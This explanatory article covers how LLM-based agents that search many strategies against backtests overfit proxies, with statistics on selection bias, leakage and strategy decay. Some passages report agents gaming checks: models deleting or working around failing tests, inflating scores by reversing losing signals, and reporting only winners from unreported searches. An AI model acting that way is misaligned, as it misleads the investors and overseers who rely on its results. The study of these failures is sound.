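# How agents overfit short-term proxies when real outcomes arrive late

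## Why do agents rely on proxies, and how can a proxy mislead them?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It reads data, writes and runs code, looks at the result and decides what to try next. The outcome of a task is the result people want from it, and for many tasks given to agents, the outcome arrives long after the work ends. A trading strategy makes or loses money over years, and other scientists can take as long to confirm or overturn a research finding. While it works, the agent has to rely on a proxy, a measure it can take immediately, such as a simulated profit or an accuracy score. An agent that tests enough candidate solutions against a proxy can end up with one that scores very well but has a poor outcome.

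Suppose an investor asks an agent for a strategy that will earn money over the next five years. The agent can't observe the five-year return yet, but it has a file of past prices. Within seconds, it can backtest any trading rule, which means simulating how the rule would have performed on those prices. If it waited for real returns instead, it could learn from its mistakes only once every five years.

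### The loop: propose, score, revise, report

The agent first proposes a rule, such as owning a share whenever its average price over the last 20 days is above its average over the last 100. It runs the rule through the backtest and gets a score. It then changes the rule, for example by replacing 20 days with 30 or by not trading in volatile weeks, and runs the backtest again. When its time or budget runs out, it reports the rule with the highest score. Every rule it scored counts as a trial, including those it doesn't report.

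The number of trials grows quickly. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use the same two-average rule in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* to show how easily a search can find the best-looking settings. If each average can cover 1 to 200 days, there are 19,900 pairs to choose from, even before varying position sizes or stop-losses. An agent makes the number of trials harder to see because it may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any result, as Gencay (2026) points out in *What survives honest evaluation?*.

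Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reports that the hedge fund company Man Group has a system called AlphaGPT that comes up with trading ideas, codes them and backtests them before humans see the output. An investment committee then reviews the output as it would a human's research. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at the firm, said in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* that what matters is whether a signal works in live trading, not whether it looks good on paper.

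The same loop works well for software. An agent that fixes a bug can run a suite of automatic tests and learn within minutes whether the fix works. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that each round of testing rules out wrong programs and leaves fewer candidates. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no equivalent check, and without new measurements, further rounds mostly add to the number of plausible analyses. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One agent found that people with more vitamin D in their blood had slightly fewer symptoms of depression, with a p-value of 0.0006 (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real relationship). The other found no relationship, with a p-value of 0.855.

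The contrast has limits, since a test suite is a proxy too. Gençay (2026) notes in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that models with access to the tests may delete or work around the ones that fail. But someone who doubts a program can write another test and run it the same evening, whereas nobody can produce another five years of stock market data on demand.

### Keeping some data back

The usual defence is to split the historical data in two. The agent chooses a candidate using the in-sample data, and the out-of-sample data play no part in the choice. In one of Gencay's experiments, an agent searched for strategies on US share prices from 2017 to 2021. The years 2022 to 2025, which the agent never saw, were the holdout used to check its pick. If the agent has overfitted, meaning that it has tuned its strategy to accidents of the earlier years, the score should fall on the holdout.

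A holdout gives a fair test only if nobody uses it to choose between strategies. Once an agent has checked ten finalists on the 2022–2025 data and reported the best one, those years have become in-sample too. Bailey and colleagues add that, with historical data, the researcher had access to the whole sample anyway, so outsiders have to trust that the holdout was kept separate. They praise one exception, in which the researchers Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, using data that did not yet exist.

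That was an extreme form of holdout and an early case of pre-registration, which means recording a hypothesis and its test before seeing the data used to test it. In the social sciences, researchers must also report every planned analysis, according to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, so that they cannot quietly drop the ones that failed. Man Group has a similar but weaker rule. Fang told AI Street that neither a human nor the AI may flip a signal after seeing its backtest. The rule is weaker because a backtest uses past prices, and whoever writes the hypothesis may already know roughly how those prices moved.

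### The Sharpe ratio and its error

The most popular score for a trading strategy is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of those excess returns, a measure of how much they vary. If government bills pay a steady 3% a year, a strategy that returns 9% a year on average with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of (9 − 3) / 12, or 0.5. For comparison, Gencay calculates that a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.42 over 2007–2016 and 0.85 over 2017–2025.

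Any such figure is an estimate. A strategy has some true ratio, and a few years of returns reveal it only roughly. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how roughly. For the simplest case, in which returns are independent of one another and all come from the same normal distribution, Bailey and colleagues give his result as follows:

variance of the estimated yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ (1 + SR²/2q) / y

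Here SR is the true yearly ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. With daily returns, q is about 252, so for a true ratio of 1 the term SR²/2q is about 0.002 and hardly matters. The standard error (the typical size of the error) is therefore about 1/√y.

A year of daily returns therefore measures a modest Sharpe ratio about as precisely as a year of monthly returns, and only more years of data improve the estimate much. For a strategy with an estimated ratio of 0.5, four years of data give a standard error of 0.5, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The same estimate would be two standard errors above zero only after 16 years. Even after the next five years, an investor will not be able to fully settle how good the strategy was over that period.

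Backtests of actual agents show errors of this size. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) covers 26 entries on a leaderboard of language-model trading agents, each with about a year of daily returns. The median 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, as the formula predicts (1.96 standard errors on each side, with a standard error of 1). The index fund's ratio doubled from one decade to the next, but the difference of 0.43 has a standard error of nearly 0.5, so chance alone could easily account for it.

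Real returns are less regular than the formula assumes. Lo found that a hedge fund's yearly ratio can be as much as 65% too high if the calculation ignores the correlation between one month's return and the next. A later paper, *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026), derives a version of the formula for markets in which calm and turbulent periods cluster. The 1/√y rule is approximate, and it applies to a single strategy chosen in advance.

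### Four reasons the score and the outcome come apart

When an agent picks a strategy in advance, estimation error is about as likely to raise its score as to lower it. When an agent tries many strategies and reports the best, the reported score is biased upward, because the winner is likely to be one whose error was favourable. Gençay describes a winning score as the sum of genuine edge, which tends to repeat on new data, and selection luck, which does not. *Backtesting* gives a simple example, in which a researcher who tries 100 variables at the usual 5% threshold should expect some to pass by chance. If all 100 are worthless, the expected number is five. An agent can address selection luck by counting its trials and requiring stronger evidence for a winner chosen from many, or by testing only one candidate on data not used in the search.

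Leakage is a separate fault, in which the candidate or its test uses information that would not have been available when the decision was made. Wang tested a rule that trades on company news and found that it earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% per trade when each headline became available only at its time of publication. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so in the first backtest the rule traded on news before it was published.

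Language models add another source of leakage because their training data covers past events. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked which way the share price went. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. The price had soared that day after news of a government loan. For dates after the model's training data ends, this kind of recall drops almost to zero. Leakage also occurs outside finance. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) documents it in 17 scientific fields, with errors that affect 329 papers.

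Counting trials does not protect against leakage. Gencay showed this by planting a rule with access to the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 35 in-sample and 51 on the holdout, and it easily passed the statistical corrections for luck because the same leak ran through all the data. Leakage has to be prevented earlier, by controlling what information the agent and its backtest can access.

A proxy may also be free of both luck and leaks and still measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of one well-known trading system in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after. Even a century of before-cost returns would only make the first figure more precise, and the investor needs to know how the system performs after costs. The agent needs a different measure, or evidence that improving the proxy improves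 the outcome.

The world may also change before the outcome arrives. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports research in which language models' readings of news headlines predicted the next day's share returns, but less accurately as the use of such models spread. Agents may speed up such changes. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* warns that funds that build on the same few models and read the same news will tend to take the same positions. No test on old data can rule out a later change, so the remedy is to watch the strategy after launch. Man Group, for example, compares live results with the original research and tracks how fast a signal decays.

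These remedies are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading and concluded that safeguards often address a different problem from the one researchers intend. Giving a model only dated news does not show that it had no memory of what happened next. Running an agent several times shows how much its results vary, but does not correct for having picked the best setting. The FinMem paper, which describes an early trading agent, reports five repeated trials and a significance test, but the agent's risk setting was chosen because it earned the most during the test period.

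### Why finance supplies most of the evidence

Checking whether a proxy misled an agent requires records of both scores and outcomes, and finance has unusually good records of both. Its scores are numerical, and *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) reports that most firms and portfolio managers rely on backtests to choose strategies and allocate money to them. Their searches cover thousands or even millions of candidate strategies. Because markets keep producing prices, anyone who has a strategy's exact rule can calculate years later what it would have earned after its backtest ended. A p-value in a psychology journal is also a number, but someone has to pay for a replication to find out whether the result holds up.

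Gencay also uses trading because statisticians in finance have built corrections for the size of a search. Any self-reporting agent could have the problem Gencay studies, but the approach has not been tested in other fields, and the numbers may not carry over to them. Share returns are very noisy, and competitors' trading erodes any known advantage, so the gap between score and outcome may well be wider in markets than elsewhere.

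Reports of trading tests also often omit details needed to judge the results. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents in a real or simulated market, and found that 50 reported a split between earlier and later data and 47 reported trading costs. Bailey and colleagues complained in 2014 that analysts rarely disclose how many trials they ran, and without that number an investor cannot tell how much of a backtest is luck.

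## How much does picking the best of many trials inflate a score?

An investor who knows how many strategies an agent tried can calculate what score to expect from the best of them by luck alone. Suppose the agent tried N worthless strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and the estimation errors are independent. Measured in standard errors, the scores are then N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent reports the largest.

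### The expected maximum

A single draw falls below x with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest of N draws falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^N. With ten worthless strategies, the chance that even the best one scores below zero is only 1 in 1,024. The average of the largest draw has no simple exact formula for general N, but Bailey and colleagues use an approximation for large N:

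expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

The formula comes from counting how many of the N draws land above a given level. Let a be the level that one draw in N exceeds on average, which is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), and let b be the distance from a up to the level that 1/e draws exceed on average. In the far tail of a normal distribution, each further step of length b divides the expected number by roughly e, so about e^(−t) draws land above a + bt on average. The chance that none do is close to exp(−e^(−t)). This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is γ, so the expected maximum is about a + γb, which rearranges to the formula above.

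For ten trials, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57. The exact value is 1.54, according to a table reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), so the approximation is already close. Dividing a figure in standard errors by the square root of the number of years converts it to a yearly Sharpe ratio.

| Independent trials, all worthless | Expected best score, in standard errors | Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data at which the expected best ratio is 1 |
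|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

Picking the best of ten worthless strategies is enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 0.70, above the 0.42 that Gencay calculated for an S&P 500 fund over 2007–2016. After that the inflation grows slowly, because the expected maximum of N trials is always below √(2 ln N). Going from a thousand trials to a million adds only about as much as the first ten did. Bailey and colleagues point out that even a simple strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and that the best of 128 worthless versions has an expected ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

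### How much data a search needs

The last column of the table is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. The expected best ratio on y years of data is the expected maximum divided by √y. Setting this equal to some target ratio and solving for y gives:

minimum backtest length in years ≈ (expected maximum / target ratio)²

For 45 trials and a target of 1, the minimum length is 2.24², or 5.0 years. With two years of data, seven trials are enough to bring the expected best ratio to about 1. The minimum length is always less than 2 ln N divided by the square of the target, a rougher bound that can be calculated without a normal distribution table. For 45 trials, this bound is 7.6 years.

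Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1. This is too strong, because 1 is the average best score across searches of that size, and many searches will fall short of it. The chance that at least one of 45 worthless strategies reaches 1 is 1 − Φ(2.24)^45, or about 44%. Raising that chance to 95% takes around 235 trials. Still, a single worthless strategy chosen in advance would have about a 1.3% chance of reaching 1.

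Bailey and colleagues note that a backtest longer than the minimum length can still be overfitted. The minimum length is a quick check on a search, while *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) turns the same idea into a test of a particular strategy.

### Tuning a rule on random prices

Bailey and colleagues also generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of everything before it. They searched these prices for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of the month to enter the market, the number of days to stay in, the loss at which to get out early, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations entered on the 11th trading day of the month, held for four days, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the other combinations gave a probability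 of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero.

The group then built an online tool that repeats the exercise and adds a test on new data. The tool tunes a rule on one random walk by trying every combination of settings, then runs the winner on a second random walk, where it performs poorly in most runs (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014, *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*). *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the best of about 20,000 combinations had a ratio of 1.59 on the prices it was tuned on and −0.18 on the new ones.

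The loss in that example is due to chance. A rule has an expected ratio of zero on new random prices, so it should make money about as often as it loses it. The 2014 paper describes one situation in which the winner's expected ratio is below zero. If each strategy's cumulative profit tends to return to a fixed level, a search will pick the strategy that has climbed furthest above its level and so has the furthest to fall. In a simulation where half of any such gap closed within 138 observations, strategies with higher in-sample ratios had lower ratios out of sample. Bailey and colleagues conclude that an overfitted backtest can be a sign of future losses. That conclusion depends on profits reverting in this way. If a strategy's daily returns are independent, selection inflates its backtest without harming its future returns.

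### Why similar trials count for less

If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.92, but Bailey and colleagues found 1.27. Many of the rules were nearly the same. For example, a rule that enters on the 11th and holds for four days usually has the same position as one that holds for five, so when one has a lucky week, the other usually does too. A ratio of 1.27 over four years is about 2.5 standard errors, which is what the formula gives for 100 independent trials, so the search's effective number of trials was closer to 100 than to 8,800. This estimate is rough because it comes from one random walk, and the best of 100 scores typically varies by about 0.4 standard errors from one search to the next.

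Ben-Haim reproduces a small example of the same effect from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the true value on average. If the errors are always identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so choosing between them adds no bias.

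Between these two cases, suppose every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ. Each score is the sum of an error shared by all trials and an individual error with standard deviation √(1 − ρ). Only the individual errors affect which trial wins, so the expected maximum is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent trials. For 100 trials, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 2.53 to 1.79 standard errors, about the same as for 16 independent trials. A correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.80, about the same as for three.

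In practice, some trials are more correlated with each other than others. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which looks for a few uncorrelated patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. To use it, an investor needs the returns of every trial, including the failures. If an agent reports only that it ran 8,800 backtests, the investor can't tell whether that amounts to a handful of independent trials or thousands.

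### How learning from earlier scores can make it worse

The calculations so far assume that the agent's choice of trials doesn't depend on the scores. Agents usually search adaptively, using the scores so far to choose what to try next. If an agent only makes small changes to its best rule, its trials will be similar and the inflation may be modest. But if it combines the parts of earlier candidates that happened to do well, it can inflate the score far more than the same number of independent trials would.

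*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple construction that applies directly to trading. Suppose an agent has five years of data and 100 worthless signals with independent returns and equal volatility. It backtests each signal, reverses the bets of those that lost money, and divides its money equally among all 100.

A worthless signal's estimated Sharpe ratio differs from zero by an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, which is 0.36 on five years of data. Reversing the signals with negative estimates makes all of these errors positive. Spreading the money over 100 independent signals keeps the average return the same but divides its standard deviation by ten, so the combined strategy has an estimated ratio of about 3.6. If the agent had reported only the best of the 100 original signals, the expected ratio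 would have been 1.13.

Combining d signals this way gives an expected score of √(2d/π) standard errors, which is 8.0 for 100 signals. An agent would need hundreds of trillions of independent trials to reach 8.0 by picking the best one, but here it ran only 101 backtests. Man Group's ban on flipping a signal after seeing its backtest would prevent this procedure, but an agent could still drop the losing signals and keep the rest. About 50 signals would remain, and their combined ratio would still be about 2.5.

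A score can be inflated even when no individual signal looks impressive. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a similar case in which a scientist tests many weak hypotheses, sees them all fail, and combines them into a strong hypothesis that passes even though the data is pure noise. If the scientist reported only successful tests, the report would omit all the failed tests behind the combined hypothesis.

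Combining parts that were selected using a holdout can also inflate the score on that holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this in a simulation with 10,000 random attributes and random yes/no labels, using 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout. The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the labels had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 5% of worthless attributes pass this test by chance, or some 500 out of 10,000. A classifier that combined 500 of them was right more than 63% of the time on both sets. Its true accuracy was 50%, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 examples is only half a percentage point.

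*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains how large the inflation can get in the worst case. A classifier's accuracy on n holdout examples can take only n + 1 values, from none right to all right, so each score can lead the agent to at most n + 1 different next trials. After k rounds, the tree of everything the agent might have tried has about (n + 1)^k candidates. This tree is fixed before anyone sees the data, so the usual formula for a fixed list of N candidates, √(2 ln N), applies to the whole tree. Replacing N with (n + 1)^k gives √(2k ln(n + 1)). The possible inflation therefore grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas for independent trials it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

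This is an upper limit, and an agent that makes little use of its scores will stay far below it. But ordinary model-building methods do use them. For example, the Bailey group's second online tool builds a forecasting equation for random returns by forward selection, which repeatedly adds whichever term most improves the score. The candidate terms include past returns, their rolling sums, powers and products. According to the 2016 paper, the resulting Sharpe ratios tend to be even higher than those of the tuned monthly rules. To reduce this overfitting, Dwork and colleagues limit how much an analyst learns from each check of the holdout.

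### When some candidates really are better

Most real searches probably include some strategies with skill. Bailey and colleagues suspect that backtests that beat the market by a wide margin usually combine a valid idea with some overfitting. The winner's score is still too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

The winner, meaning the option with the highest score, scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's overestimate, its score minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate is zero on average, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the scores. The winner's average overestimate therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whenever there is some chance of choosing wrongly.

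The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options with evenly spaced true values and a standard error of 1 for each estimate. If all three are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average. This falls to 0.54 with a gap of 1 between neighbours, and to 0.07 with a gap of 3, because the best option then wins 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of an error in its simulation, so the bias shrinks more slowly than it reported.

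To estimate how good a winner really is, an investor needs to know how much the candidates differ in skill. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each score has an independent error with variance σ². Then:

expected true value = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

The formula multiplies each score's distance from the mean by a fraction, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. For example, if 100 strategies have true Sharpe ratios with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and each is tested on five years of data, the signal variance is 0.09 and the error variance is 1/5, or 0.20. The fraction is then 0.09/0.29, or 31%. The scores have a standard deviation of √0.29, or 0.54, so the best of 100 should score about 2.53 × 0.54 = 1.36. Its expected true ratio is 31% of that, or 0.42.

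| Strategies tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.54 |

Searching more widely finds better strategies here, but the score rises much faster than the true ratio. With 20 years of data instead of five, the average score of the best of 100 strategies would fall to 0.95, while its expected true ratio would rise to 0.61. An investor who compared the two backtests by score would prefer the strategy from the five-year test, which has the lower expected true ratio.

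Shrinkage can also change which strategy ranks first. With the same spread of skill, a ratio of 1.2 over two years shrinks to 0.18, whereas a ratio of 0.6 over ten years shrinks only to 0.28, so the strategy with the longer record is the better choice.

The number of trials doesn't appear in the shrinkage formula. If the assumptions hold, a strategy with a score of 1.36 has an expected true ratio of 0.42 whether it was the best of 100 or the only one tested. A larger search only makes such scores more common. But the spread of skill is hard to know in advance. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if the assumed distribution is wrong, and that people who are unsure tend to assume one that is too wide. In the example, someone who believed the standard deviation of true ratios was 0.6 rather than 0.3 would expect 0.88 from the winner, about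 twice the correct figure. A full record of the scores helps because subtracting the error variance from the variance of all the scores estimates the variance of the true ratios, which can't be estimated from the winner's score alone.

The best correction also depends on what the investor wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three easily confused quantities. In the example with 100 strategies, the winner's score is 0.94 above its own true ratio and 0.60 above the best available strategy's true ratio, which averages about 0.76. The difference, 0.34, is the regret, which is what the investor loses by not picking the best strategy.

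Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments, mostly with two options, and found that no correction was best in every case. When the options were similar, the least biased estimates came from cross-fitting, which chooses a winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another. When the options were far apart, the uncorrected score did best. Choosing by the uncorrected scores also kept regret lowest, so an agent may do well to use all its data to pick a winner, even if it needs another method to predict how that winner will perform. Corrections also tend to make the estimate noisier, so a company that corrects for bias when testing a replacement for something that already works may no longer be able to tell whether the replacement is better.

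## What happened to trading strategies after they were published or sold?

Many strategies published or sold years ago now have real results to compare with their backtests. Most earned less afterwards, but the average fall ranges from about a quarter of the original return to all of it, depending on the study. People may have selected strategies whose backtests were partly lucky, competitors may have copied them until little profit was left, or the conditions that suited them may have ended. An investor discounting a new backtest needs to know how much each cause matters, because keeping a strategy secret makes copying less likely but doesn't reduce the effect of luck.

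### Published predictors

Finance journals have published hundreds of predictors, which are company characteristics that seem related to later share returns, such as a low price relative to book value. To test one, researchers usually simulate a portfolio that buys the stocks ranked best on it and bets against those ranked worst.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. They compared each predictor's returns over three periods: the original sample (27 years on average), the gap between the end of the sample and publication (nearly five years), and the years after publication (13 on average, ending in 2013). The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original sample. Monthly returns were 26% lower (0.15 percentage points) in the gap and 58% lower (0.34 percentage points) after publication.

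The gap between the end of a study's sample and its publication helps separate the causes of decay, because they begin at different times. Selection luck raises returns only within the sample, since later months played no part in choosing the predictor. Competition can't begin until traders know about the predictor, which for most of them is around publication. The 26% fall during the gap is therefore an estimate of the effect of luck, and the further fall of 32 points after publication is an estimate of the effect of competition. A general change in markets would affect all predictors in the same months, regardless of when each was published. McLean and Pontiff removed such changes by comparing each predictor with the average predictor in the same month, and the fall after publication was still 53%.

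The split is rough. Working papers appeared online about a year before the journal versions on average, so some traders could act during the gap, and McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on luck's share of the returns. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) adds that the gap is too short for a precise estimate. The estimate's standard error is about 10 points, so luck could account for anything from 0% to 46% of the published returns. Returns stayed about the same in the first 12 months after the sample and fell only later. The effect of luck should have disappeared as soon as the sample ended, so either the predictors had a good year by chance or much of the 26% has another cause.

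Returns fell most for the predictors with the best backtests, as an investor who uses shrinkage would expect. In McLean and Pontiff's estimates, a predictor that earned 1% a month in-sample earned about 0.63% between the end of the sample and publication, while one that earned 0.3% hardly changed. But high returns also attract traders, so this pattern alone doesn't show whether luck or competition explains the decline.

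Trading records give more direct evidence of competition. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks a predictor selects, and short sellers bet more heavily against the stocks it ranks worst. The predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as they would if the same funds were trading all of them. Returns after publication were lower for predictors whose stocks are cheap to trade, which are the easiest to copy.

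Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, attribute more of the decline to overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published strategies, dropped those with an in-sample Sharpe ratio below 0.3, and found that the ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in how far strategies fell, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to the fall. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. These included the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, and how much the backtest changed when the researchers removed a few stocks. Measures of how easily competitors could trade the strategy added almost nothing to the explanation.

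The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If competitors took the same share of every strategy's return, competition would explain much of the average fall but not the differences between strategies, which Falck and colleagues were explaining. The effect of publication year is also ambiguous, since later researchers may have searched harder for strategies and later traders may have copied them faster.

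Predictors of stock returns held up no better after the sample period when their discoverers had attributed them to risk. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) found that these predictors lost 71% of their returns, compared with 42% for the others, though the difference is only marginally significant. Returns that come from risk might be expected to last, because investors should go on demanding a reward for risk after they read about it.

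### Strategies sold by banks and fund companies

Investment banks use backtests to sell "alternative beta" strategies, which follow fixed rules and which clients can buy much as they would a fund. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their live results and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio. The median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, according to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the 215 strategies were chosen from about 3,000 because they had enough data, on average 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results.

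A ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years is 3.9 standard errors above zero, and someone searching through worthless strategies would need more than 10,000 independent trials to expect a best score that high. The median live ratio was still positive, so the banks probably had some real effects to work with. But the percentage drop in the ratio was over 30 points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, as we would expect if the designers had used the extra settings to fit past data. The strategies were also live during many of the same years, so bad conditions in those years could have hurt most of them.

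A later study by Suhonen and Lennkh covered 349 live strategies from 17 banks. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* reports that the strategies earned 0.80% a year above the risk-free rate before fees over 2008–2017, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. These figures imply a volatility of 0.9%, so they must describe a mix of many strategies whose ups and downs largely cancelled out. The Sharpe ratio for the share-trading strategies was 0.21.

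Smart-beta funds are exchange-traded funds that weight shares by some rule other than company size, for example by favouring cheap shares. Each fund tracks an index, which usually has a backtest that starts years before the fund. *The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2024) examined the indexes behind 238 US funds and measured each index's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the overall market would have earned. Alpha averaged 2.77% a year over the 13 or so years before a fund's listing and −0.44% over the six or so years after it. Both figures are for the indexes, so the funds' fees and trading costs can't explain the fall.

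Huang and colleagues tested several other explanations. They compared each index with the oldest index of the same style, in case that whole style of investing had gone out of fashion, and the fall was about as large. The fall also remained when they used only the years after academics had published the style, so publication wasn't the cause either. Larger funds didn't fall further than smaller ones, which they would have done if investors' money had crowded out the profits.

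The fall was larger when the designers had more freedom. It was larger for indexes that combined several styles and for those the fund company had built itself or apparently commissioned, and smaller for indexes limited to the members of an existing index, such as the S&P 500. In one case, an index provider whose value index had not beaten the market for years released an "enhanced" version in December 2014. It was well ahead of the market in its backtest but fell behind after a fund began to track it. Good backtests also attracted money. An increase of one standard deviation in returns before listing was associated with monthly inflows 6 percentage points higher in the fund's first year, when the median inflow was 11%.

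Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025 and reached a different conclusion, that their backtests mostly reflected favourable conditions before launch. Liu, who works at an asset manager, scaled every strategy to a volatility of 10% and compared the six or twelve months before each launch with the same length of time after it. Annualised returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower after launch. Liu then measured each strategy against the average of others of its type, such as momentum strategies, and found that the backtest was almost no help in predicting later performance relative to those peers. The fall in returns was over 4 percentage points larger for strategies launched when their type had been doing unusually well than for those launched when it had been doing badly.

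The choice of period may explain part of the disagreement. Liu's 12-month comparison is better at detecting well-timed launches, because a good year just before launch dominates it. That year barely affects the 13-year average used by Huang and colleagues, which is better at detecting a backtest that is too high throughout. Liu's peer averages could also hide some overfitting if they include the backtested returns of strategies that had not yet launched. Well-timed launches and overfitting both disappoint buyers, but overfitting is harder to check for. An investor can look for a recent hot streak in similar strategies, but sellers rarely describe the search that produced a strategy.

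### When someone counts the backtests

Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms, kept records of its users' backtests. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) used these records to study 888 algorithms with at least six months of data from after the algorithm was written. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio afterwards.

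Short test periods would make that figure low even if the backtests were useful. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of 100 strategies, even knowing every true ratio exactly would explain only about 4% of the variation in six-month results.

The stronger evidence of overfitting is that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests. Short test periods add noise to every algorithm's gap, but there is no reason that noise would make the gap grow with the number of backtests. The study can't prove that the extra backtests caused the larger gap, since people may test weak or complicated ideas more often, but selection bias would produce the same pattern. The other studies of published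 and sold strategies couldn't test for this pattern because nobody had counted the trials.

### Do most published predictors replicate?

Researchers also disagree about how many published predictors, often called factors, were ever real. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu argue that most claimed findings in financial economics are "likely false" and that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0. A t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, or roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Over 27 years, the usual threshold of 2 requires a Sharpe ratio of about 0.38, and a threshold of 3 requires about 0.58.

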